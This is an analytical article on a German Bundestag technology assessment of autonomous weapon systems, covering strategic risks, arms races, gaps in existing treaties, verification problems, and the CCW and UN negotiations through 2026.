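Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, a state's assured ability to retaliate after being attacked. Russia and China already believed that American missile defences and precise conventional weapons were weakening their ability to retaliate. Grünwald and Kehl imagine autonomous aircraft or cruise missiles that find missile silos or nuclear-armed submarines, wait nearby undetected, and destroy them all at once on command, even without nuclear weapons.

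A state that feared such an attack might build more nuclear weapons, which would make disarmament harder. It might also plan to launch its missiles as soon as it received a warning, before it could lose them. A false alarm could then start a nuclear war. Altmann counts about a dozen known Cold War cases in which warning systems wrongly reported a nuclear attack and preparations for a launch began.

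Grünwald and Kehl do not estimate how feasible the attack would be. Submarines are probably the hardest targets, because the craft following them would have to receive the attack order deep under water. But Grünwald and Kehl argue that even a well-founded suspicion that an opponent was building such a force would be highly destabilising.

Hacking could have a similar effect. Grünwald and Kehl warn that malicious code could lie unnoticed in an autonomous weapon until an enemy used it to disable the weapon or take it over. Schwartz and Horowitz cite war games in which officers, officials and academics could exploit a weakness in an opponent's nuclear command system. Many did, and in one scenario 11% to 21% of the groups with this option launched a nuclear attack.

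### Arms races

A state that suspects a rival of developing AWS has a reason to develop its own, which gives the rival a reason to speed up. Both then feel more threatened and spend more. Governments can also use the supposed threat to justify programmes they already wanted.

Grünwald and Kehl saw the beginnings of an arms race in autonomous weapon systems (AWS) between the United States and China, with Russia trying to catch up. Their main example was the western Pacific, where American aircraft carriers had operated with little interference. China was building up the means to keep them out, and autonomous weapons at sea and in the air would help it do so. The United States would very probably want its own AWS to keep its access. India was already competing with Pakistan and China, and South Korea with North Korea, so buying AWS could add to those rivalries.

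The war in Ukraine has driven competition more directly. Both armies turned to autonomous guidance partly because they faced jamming every day, a reason that did not depend on guessing a rival's secret plans. A treaty or an exchange of information might reduce mutual suspicion, but it would do little to reduce the need for weapons that work under jamming.

### Costly systems and cheap copies

Much of the technology behind AWS comes from civilian companies. Grünwald and Kehl found that the essential knowledge and components were in principle freely available, apart from weapons, powerful engines and special materials such as armour. In *Internationale Rüstungskontrollbemühungen zu autonomen Waffensystemen*, Alwardt and Polle (2018), two of the experts behind TAB's security study, stress that software is easier to obtain, copy and pass on than hardware. An update could make a partly autonomous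 weapon fully autonomous, and someone could arm a civilian robot and change its software in the same way.

Grünwald and Kehl nevertheless expected powerful AWS to remain expensive and slow to develop. States and armed groups with less money could convert civilian technology instead. The converted weapons would have smaller payloads, shorter ranges and less reliability, but could still function largely autonomously. States without AWS might also turn to nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction to deter those with AWS, though Grünwald and Kehl doubted that these would be easier to acquire.

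The assessment was also cautious about terrorism, saying that small armed drones might appeal to terrorists but that attacks by Islamic State had shown that much simpler means could have similar effects. Russia builds drones from widely available parts, but this is weak evidence of what a terrorist group could achieve, because Russia is a large state with factories and constant combat experience.

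Competition for exports could speed up the spread of larger systems. China and Israel were especially active sellers of armed drones, and the United States relaxed its export rules in 2018. Altmann counted about 30 countries with remotely controlled armed drones in 2019 and expected the number to rise.

### What existing agreements cover

No arms-control treaty that Grünwald and Kehl examined mentions autonomous weapons. Several could still apply, because they define weapons by type, range or purpose and do not require a crew. The negotiators of the treaty on conventional forces in Europe apparently left crews out on purpose, fearing that unmanned weapons could otherwise get around its limits. By December 2026, however, three of the main agreements had lapsed:

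| Treaty | What it restricts | Does it cover AWS? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional Armed Forces in Europe | Numbers of tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters | Yes, if they fit one of these types | Obsolete since 2015 |
| INF Treaty | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Disputed for armed drones | Ended in August 2019 |
| New START | Long-range nuclear missiles and heavy bombers | Yes, if they have strategic range and can carry nuclear weapons | Expired in February 2026 |
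| Chemical and biological weapons conventions | Chemical and biological weapons, and equipment for delivering them | Yes, if built to deliver such weapons | In force |

New START limited the United States and Russia each to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, with 1,550 warheads. Either side could demand a review of whether a new type of weapon fell under the treaty. Grünwald and Kehl thought this provision would apply to nuclear-armed unmanned aircraft and submarines with strategic range. Such a review might therefore have covered Russia's Poseidon torpedo. When they wrote, it was uncertain whether the treaty would survive beyond 2021. The two governments extended it by five years, and it has now expired.

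Russia had offered to keep the New START limits, but the United States wanted a better agreement that included China, according to Kommersant (2026) in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* ("How the American 'better' became the enemy of the good"). In *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. That period ended in August. In late September the Kremlin said that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday", as DeCamp (2026) reported in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*. The American, Russian and Chinese leaders agreed in Shenzhen in November on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to Blinova (2026) of the Russian state outlet Sputnik, in *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, but such an agreement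 does not replace the old limits.

Export controls have gaps. The Missile Technology Control Regime is a voluntary arrangement among 35 states. Its strictest category covers rockets and unmanned aircraft that can carry at least 500 kg over at least 300 km, which members should in principle not export. A looser category covers systems with smaller payloads that can fly more than 300 km, and members can decide whether to export these. A short-range attack drone carrying a few kilograms of explosive falls into neither category. China, Israel, Iran, North Korea and Pakistan are not members, although Israel follows the rules. American drone makers wanted armed drones removed from the regime, arguing that its rules put them at a disadvantage against Chinese competitors.

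The Wassenaar Arrangement, under which 42 states coordinate controls on arms and dual-use goods, lists unmanned aircraft and underwater vehicles. It also covers some software, such as programs for analysing sensor data, so members could add critical software for AWS. The Arms Trade Treaty sets standards for the trade in conventional weapons and refers to the UN arms register, which has had a separate entry for armed drones since 2016. But reporting to the register is voluntary and patchy. Germany reported exporting seven tanks to Singapore and one to Switzerland in 2016, while neither country reported importing any.

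Alwardt and Polle conclude that limits based only on hardware are increasingly unrealistic. An inspector can count tanks or measure a missile's range, but a software update can make a weapon autonomous without changing its exterior.

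## The arms-control options and how the report was received

Grünwald and Kehl's ninth chapter covers preventive arms control, in which states agree on limits before armies deploy a weapon. Members of the CCW set a precedent in 1995 when they banned the use of blinding lasers. More often, as the international lawyer Robin Geiß observed, states have adopted limits at least one war too late. Scharre argued that a ban's chances depend on how horrible a weapon seems compared with how useful it is. Blinding lasers were cruel and had little military value, but AWS are expected to offer large advantages, so the states most able to build them have the least reason to give them up.

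### What states wanted

By November 2018, 28 states, few of them with an advanced arms industry, were calling for a ban on AWS. They argued that machines must never decide whether a person lives or dies. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of 120 countries, wanted a binding treaty and a moratorium on developing and using the weapons until the treaty was in place.

The British government considered existing law sufficient because responsible armed forces already review every new weapon. Russia took a similar position and doubted that anyone could write universal criteria for human control. The United States argued that more precise weapons might kill fewer civilians, so negotiating restrictions would be premature until states understood the technology better. Other delegations also thought too little was known to regulate AWS at all.

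China said it supported a binding protocol on the use of AWS, but not on their development or production. Its definition was also very narrow, covering only weapons that could not be stopped once activated and that killed regardless of the circumstances and the type of target. Few armies would want such a weapon, so a ban on it would restrict China very little. Grünwald and Kehl call the Chinese position ambivalent and hard to determine. France's definition covered only weapons with no link at all to the military chain of command, and France added that such a weapon would be militarily useless.

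Germany had a milder version of the same problem. For two parliamentary terms, its governments had promised to work towards outlawing weapons that take life-and-death decisions away from people, but in Geneva its diplomats rejected only weapons that exclude humans completely. Grünwald and Kehl point out that this leaves wide scope for weapons under minimal human supervision. They observe that Germany had held back its own views in Geneva to mediate, and suggest that the ministries agree on a detailed German position on human control.

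### Staying in the CCW or leaving it

The first option is to keep working through the CCW, where Germany and France had made a joint proposal in November 2017. It had several parts:

- **A political declaration.** States would affirm that humans make the final decision to use lethal force and keep sufficient control over lethal weapons, and that international humanitarian law applies in full.
- **Voluntary openness.** States would compare how they review new weapons, exchange information and let observers attend demonstrations of future systems.
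- **A code of conduct.** This would follow later and set politically binding rules for developing and using AWS.
- **A committee of technical experts.** It would regularly brief states on new developments.

Many states welcomed the proposed declaration as a middle way. Campaigners and some delegations found it too weak, and Grünwald and Kehl largely agree that it would only restate what everyone already accepted. They still see value in the talks, which include the main military powers and keep the subject on the international agenda even when they produce no results. But every member has a veto, so the likely result is a minimal consensus. Meanwhile, AWS could spread so widely that agreement becomes harder.

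Germany could instead join a coalition of willing states, campaign groups and international organisations, modelled on the Ottawa process that produced the ban on anti-personnel mines. Such a coalition can write rules quickly and hope that others will join. Grünwald and Kehl object that China, Russia and the United States have never joined the mine ban, even though mines are of limited use to strong armies. They think an AWS treaty would hardly help without the leading military powers, though less ambitious rules might attract more of them. The precedent has weakened since they wrote, because Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have left the mine treaty over the threat they feel from Russia.

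The most far-reaching option is for Germany to renounce AWS unilaterally, in a binding and verifiable form. This would follow from the weight its constitution gives to human dignity. Other states might follow the example, though the great powers might ignore it. The government would first have to draw a credible line between permitted and forbidden uses of AI, then adapt its research funding and export policy accordingly. Germany could also renounce AWS on security grounds, but then the line would be even harder to draw, because highly automated weapons that still have a human in the loop can also destabilise a crisis.

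### New forums, old treaties and export rules

The CCW talks concentrate on humanitarian law. Grünwald and Kehl found that no international forum was properly discussing arms races and unintended escalation. One remedy would be a framework convention with regular meetings and a small secretariat, to which states could add firmer commitments later. The Vienna Convention on the ozone layer began this way, and the Montreal Protocol later strengthened it. Governments could also set up a less formal group, like the OECD's working party on biotechnology and nanotechnology. Such forums are easier to start than treaty negotiations. The ozone comparison is too favourable, though, because a thinner ozone layer harms every country, whereas a state that gives up AWS may hand an advantage to its rival.

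Another option is to revive conventional arms control in Europe. A successor to the defunct treaty on conventional forces could cover unmanned weapons, limit their numbers or capabilities, and perhaps include more states. Grünwald and Kehl think this would ease tensions regardless of what happened with AWS. They conceded that the political conditions were difficult even before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

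Export rules could slow the spread of AWS. States might create a special regime under the Arms Trade Treaty, or begin by monitoring exports through the UN arms register. Monitoring might also reveal which states were trying to acquire the weapons. But controls can damage trade and provoke retaliation, and they give excluded countries a reason to find other suppliers. They must also leave room for civilian uses of the same technology. Software is the hardest part to control, partly because researchers often publish their source code. Governments could restrict sales of dangerous small drones, or require owners to register them, to guard against use by criminals and terrorists.

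Finally, Grünwald and Kehl list steps Germany could take at home. These include a commission of ministries, researchers, campaign groups and members of parliament, and guidelines on autonomous weapons in the Bundeswehr, the German armed forces. They also say Germany's national AI strategy should cover military uses.

The options do not exclude each other, and Grünwald and Kehl do not rank them. That suits an office that advises every party in parliament, but it leaves open the hardest choice, which is whether to seek consensus in Geneva or form a coalition outside those talks. A government that seeks consensus has a reason not to antagonise the states it needs in Geneva, while a coalition would have to go ahead without those states.

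### Why verification is hard

A treaty need not forbid AWS altogether. It could restrict them to unpopulated areas, keep them at a distance from schools, or require that a human can still call off an attack at a late stage. But the stricter the agreement, the more each side needs proof that the others are complying. The Hamburg experts who wrote TAB's security study compared the main approaches:

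| Approach | Form | Verification |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosing one's own stocks of AWS | Confidence-building, possible for one state alone | Voluntary |
| Giving up possession or use under a code of conduct | Confidence-building, possible for one state alone | Voluntary |
| Controlling or monitoring exports | Non-proliferation, possible for one state alone | Voluntary |
| Restricting how armies may use AWS | National rules or a binding treaty | Voluntary for national rules, possibly necessary for a treaty |
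| Capping arsenals, regionally or worldwide | Binding treaty | Necessary |
| Banning AWS worldwide | Binding treaty | Necessary |

The most important feature to verify, a weapon's autonomy, is also the hardest to check because it lies in the software. Foreign inspectors would have to read the code that controls the weapon, and few governments would let them. Even if a government did, it could change the code with an update as soon as the inspectors had left.

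As a partial solution, Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that each weapon carry a black box that records its operations in encrypted, tamper-proof form. If there were good reason to suspect an unlawful attack, investigators could examine the record without learning military secrets. Grünwald and Kehl object that such a record would not show what weapons a state was developing or holding in reserve, which is what its rivals most need to know.

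Silja Vöneky (2020), a professor of international law at the University of Freiburg, is more confident. She argues that states could ban autonomous weapons without difficulty if they had the political will, just as they defined and banned chemical weapons. They could limit the ban to weapons that can kill or seriously wound people. She thinks it would not be too hard to prove that a state had used such weapons. A ban on development would be harder to enforce, but the Chemical Weapons Convention offers a model that still allows peaceful research.

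She is probably right that the dispute over definitions is mainly political. The comparison with chemical weapons is weaker when it comes to proving a violation. A nerve agent leaves traces that a laboratory can identify, whereas the wreck of a drone may not show whether a person or its software chose the target. Investigators would need the recorded data, and the state under suspicion would often have the best access to it.

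Grünwald and Kehl concluded that there was still time to regulate autonomous weapons, but that it was running out. As armies build autonomous functions into weapons of every kind, later regulation becomes difficult or impossible. Grünwald and Kehl therefore urged governments to begin the diplomacy at once, warning that it would take a long time.

### Geneva and New York up to 2026

The CCW states adopted eleven guiding principles in 2019, which partly overlapped with the Franco-German declaration but were not binding. In 2023 they asked their expert group to draft the elements of a possible agreement by 2026. The group finished its text in September 2026, and it included a definition of the weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

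Delegates made concessions to reach agreement. Rohrbach (2026) writes in *Maschine am Abzug* ("Machine on the trigger") that American and Russian delegates attacked even wording that had seemed settled for years. The final text dropped references to ethical standards and human rights, along with a requirement that a person check targets generated by AI. Delegates also weakened or removed guidance on existing law, including guidance on when states must review a weapon again, for example after a software update.

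The five-yearly review conference followed from 16 to 20 November 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates to move towards a legally binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", as Deen (2026), in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, reported. A clear majority initially backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, traces how the text shrank:

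1. By Thursday evening, delegates had put all the operative parts in brackets, the usual sign of disagreement. One alternative replaced "negotiate" with "consider and formulate".
2. On Friday afternoon the protocol became a "framework protocol", which would mainly specify and codify existing law. Hardly anyone seemed to know what the term meant.
3. During the night it turned into "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements".
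4. At about two in the morning, the proposal was to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate".
5. By half past three both were gone. The states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

AP's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes the outcome as a commitment to develop regulations by 2028. That is accurate, but the states did not settle whether the regulations would be binding, and either Russia or the United States can still veto them. Løvold, who favours a treaty, concludes that states serious about protecting people will now have to pursue one elsewhere.

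The UN General Assembly is one obvious forum outside the CCW, because it decides by majority. It adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, and another a year later by 166 to 3. The United States voted for the 2023 resolution but against the one in 2025. In October 2026, 163 states backed a further resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. These resolutions are not binding, and they show that a coalition outside the CCW could be large, but not that the leading military powers would join it, which was Grünwald and Kehl's objection.

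### German policy since the study

Germany has stayed close to a middle position in the negotiations. The coalition that took office in 2021 rejected lethal autonomous weapons that are entirely beyond human control and promised to push for outlawing them. In 2022 Germany, France and five other European states proposed a two-tier approach in Geneva. States would outlaw weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and regulate the rest. This proposal went further than the 2017 declaration but kept the narrow definition that Grünwald and Kehl had criticised. These positions continue earlier ones, so they don't show that the study influenced the government.

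Germany has not made a binding commitment to renounce autonomous weapons that others could verify. The Bundestag approved weapons for the Bundeswehr's remotely piloted Heron TP drones in 2022, and the Bundeswehr has since ordered attack drones such as the HX-2 from the Munich company Helsing. Helsing says the HX-2 can search for and re-identify targets without a continuous data link, while a human operator can stay "in or on the loop" for critical decisions. Germany's official position would allow such a weapon. Whether it is under meaningful human control depends on what the operator knows and does before each attack.

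Dahlmann and Dickow had identified this gap in 2019 in *Preventive Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, written for the German Institute for International and Security Affairs (SWP), a Berlin think tank that advises the government and parliament. Their main advice was that Germany should first define "human control", for example in a defence ministry strategy paper. The strategy paper should also set the political and legal limits for autonomous functions in the Bundeswehr and align military research with them. Parliament could then debate it and endorse its principles in a resolution.

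TAB's study lists similar ideas among many others, whereas Dahlmann and Dickow put them first. They also wanted the EU states to adopt a common position and the CCW talks to become real negotiations. Like Grünwald and Kehl, they saw a political declaration as a useful step, but they warned that it might stop further negotiations. They were also firmer on principle, holding that autonomous weapons would violate their victims' dignity and that no technical improvement could change this.

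The EU did set one binding limit. Its European Defence Fund, which pays for joint military research and development, may not finance lethal autonomous weapons that do not allow meaningful human control over strikes against people. Both studies had reported this rule as a draft, and it became law in 2021. Member states can still develop such weapons with their own money.

### How parliament, experts and the press responded

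In its foreword, the Bundestag's research committee called the study a well-founded and valuable basis for parliament's coming work on the subject. Rapporteurs from all six parliamentary groups, from the far-right AfD to the Left Party, signed the foreword. The committee, which had commissioned the study, took no position there on a ban or any other option.

TAB presented the results at a public expert session on 4 November 2020. The day before, the Science Media Center, which supplies journalists with expert comment, had published statements from scientists. Vöneky found the study's overviews of definitions, technology and political prospects helpful, but thought its treatment of international law was much too brief. She also objected that Grünwald and Kehl discuss responsibility mainly under ethics, although liability for war crimes is a legal question.

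Her sharpest criticism is that the strict liability Grünwald and Kehl suggested is completely unrealistic. Making a commander personally liable would contradict the basic principles of German state liability law and of international law, and states that want to use such weapons will not voluntarily accept strict liability themselves. She therefore thinks the study spreads unjustified optimism about the law. The criticism matters for the policy options because a government that expects courts to fill the responsibility gap has less reason to seek a ban.

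If states do not ban autonomous weapons, Vöneky wants them to prove through practical tests in many situations that a weapon obeys the law at least as well as an average soldier. Manufacturers' assurances would not be enough. Grünwald and Kehl had doubted that human performance was the right standard, but Vöneky makes it stricter by allowing a state to use the weapon only in the kinds of situation where it had passed the tests.

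Press coverage focused more on the dangers than on the remedies. TAB lists an interview with Grünwald on the radio station Deutschlandfunk and a news agency report on the expert session, both from 4 November 2020. In early 2021, the web portals web.de and GMX ran an article on the fear of a "flash war", *Spektrum der Wissenschaft* interviewed Grünwald about exchanges of fire at machine speed, and *Spiegel* mentioned the study in an article on a race between combat robots. The latest item, from June 2024, is about whether AI makes an accidental nuclear war more likely.

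All the outlets on that list are German, and there is little sign that the study played a part in the international debate. Diplomats and researchers who do not read German could read only the four-page English summary.
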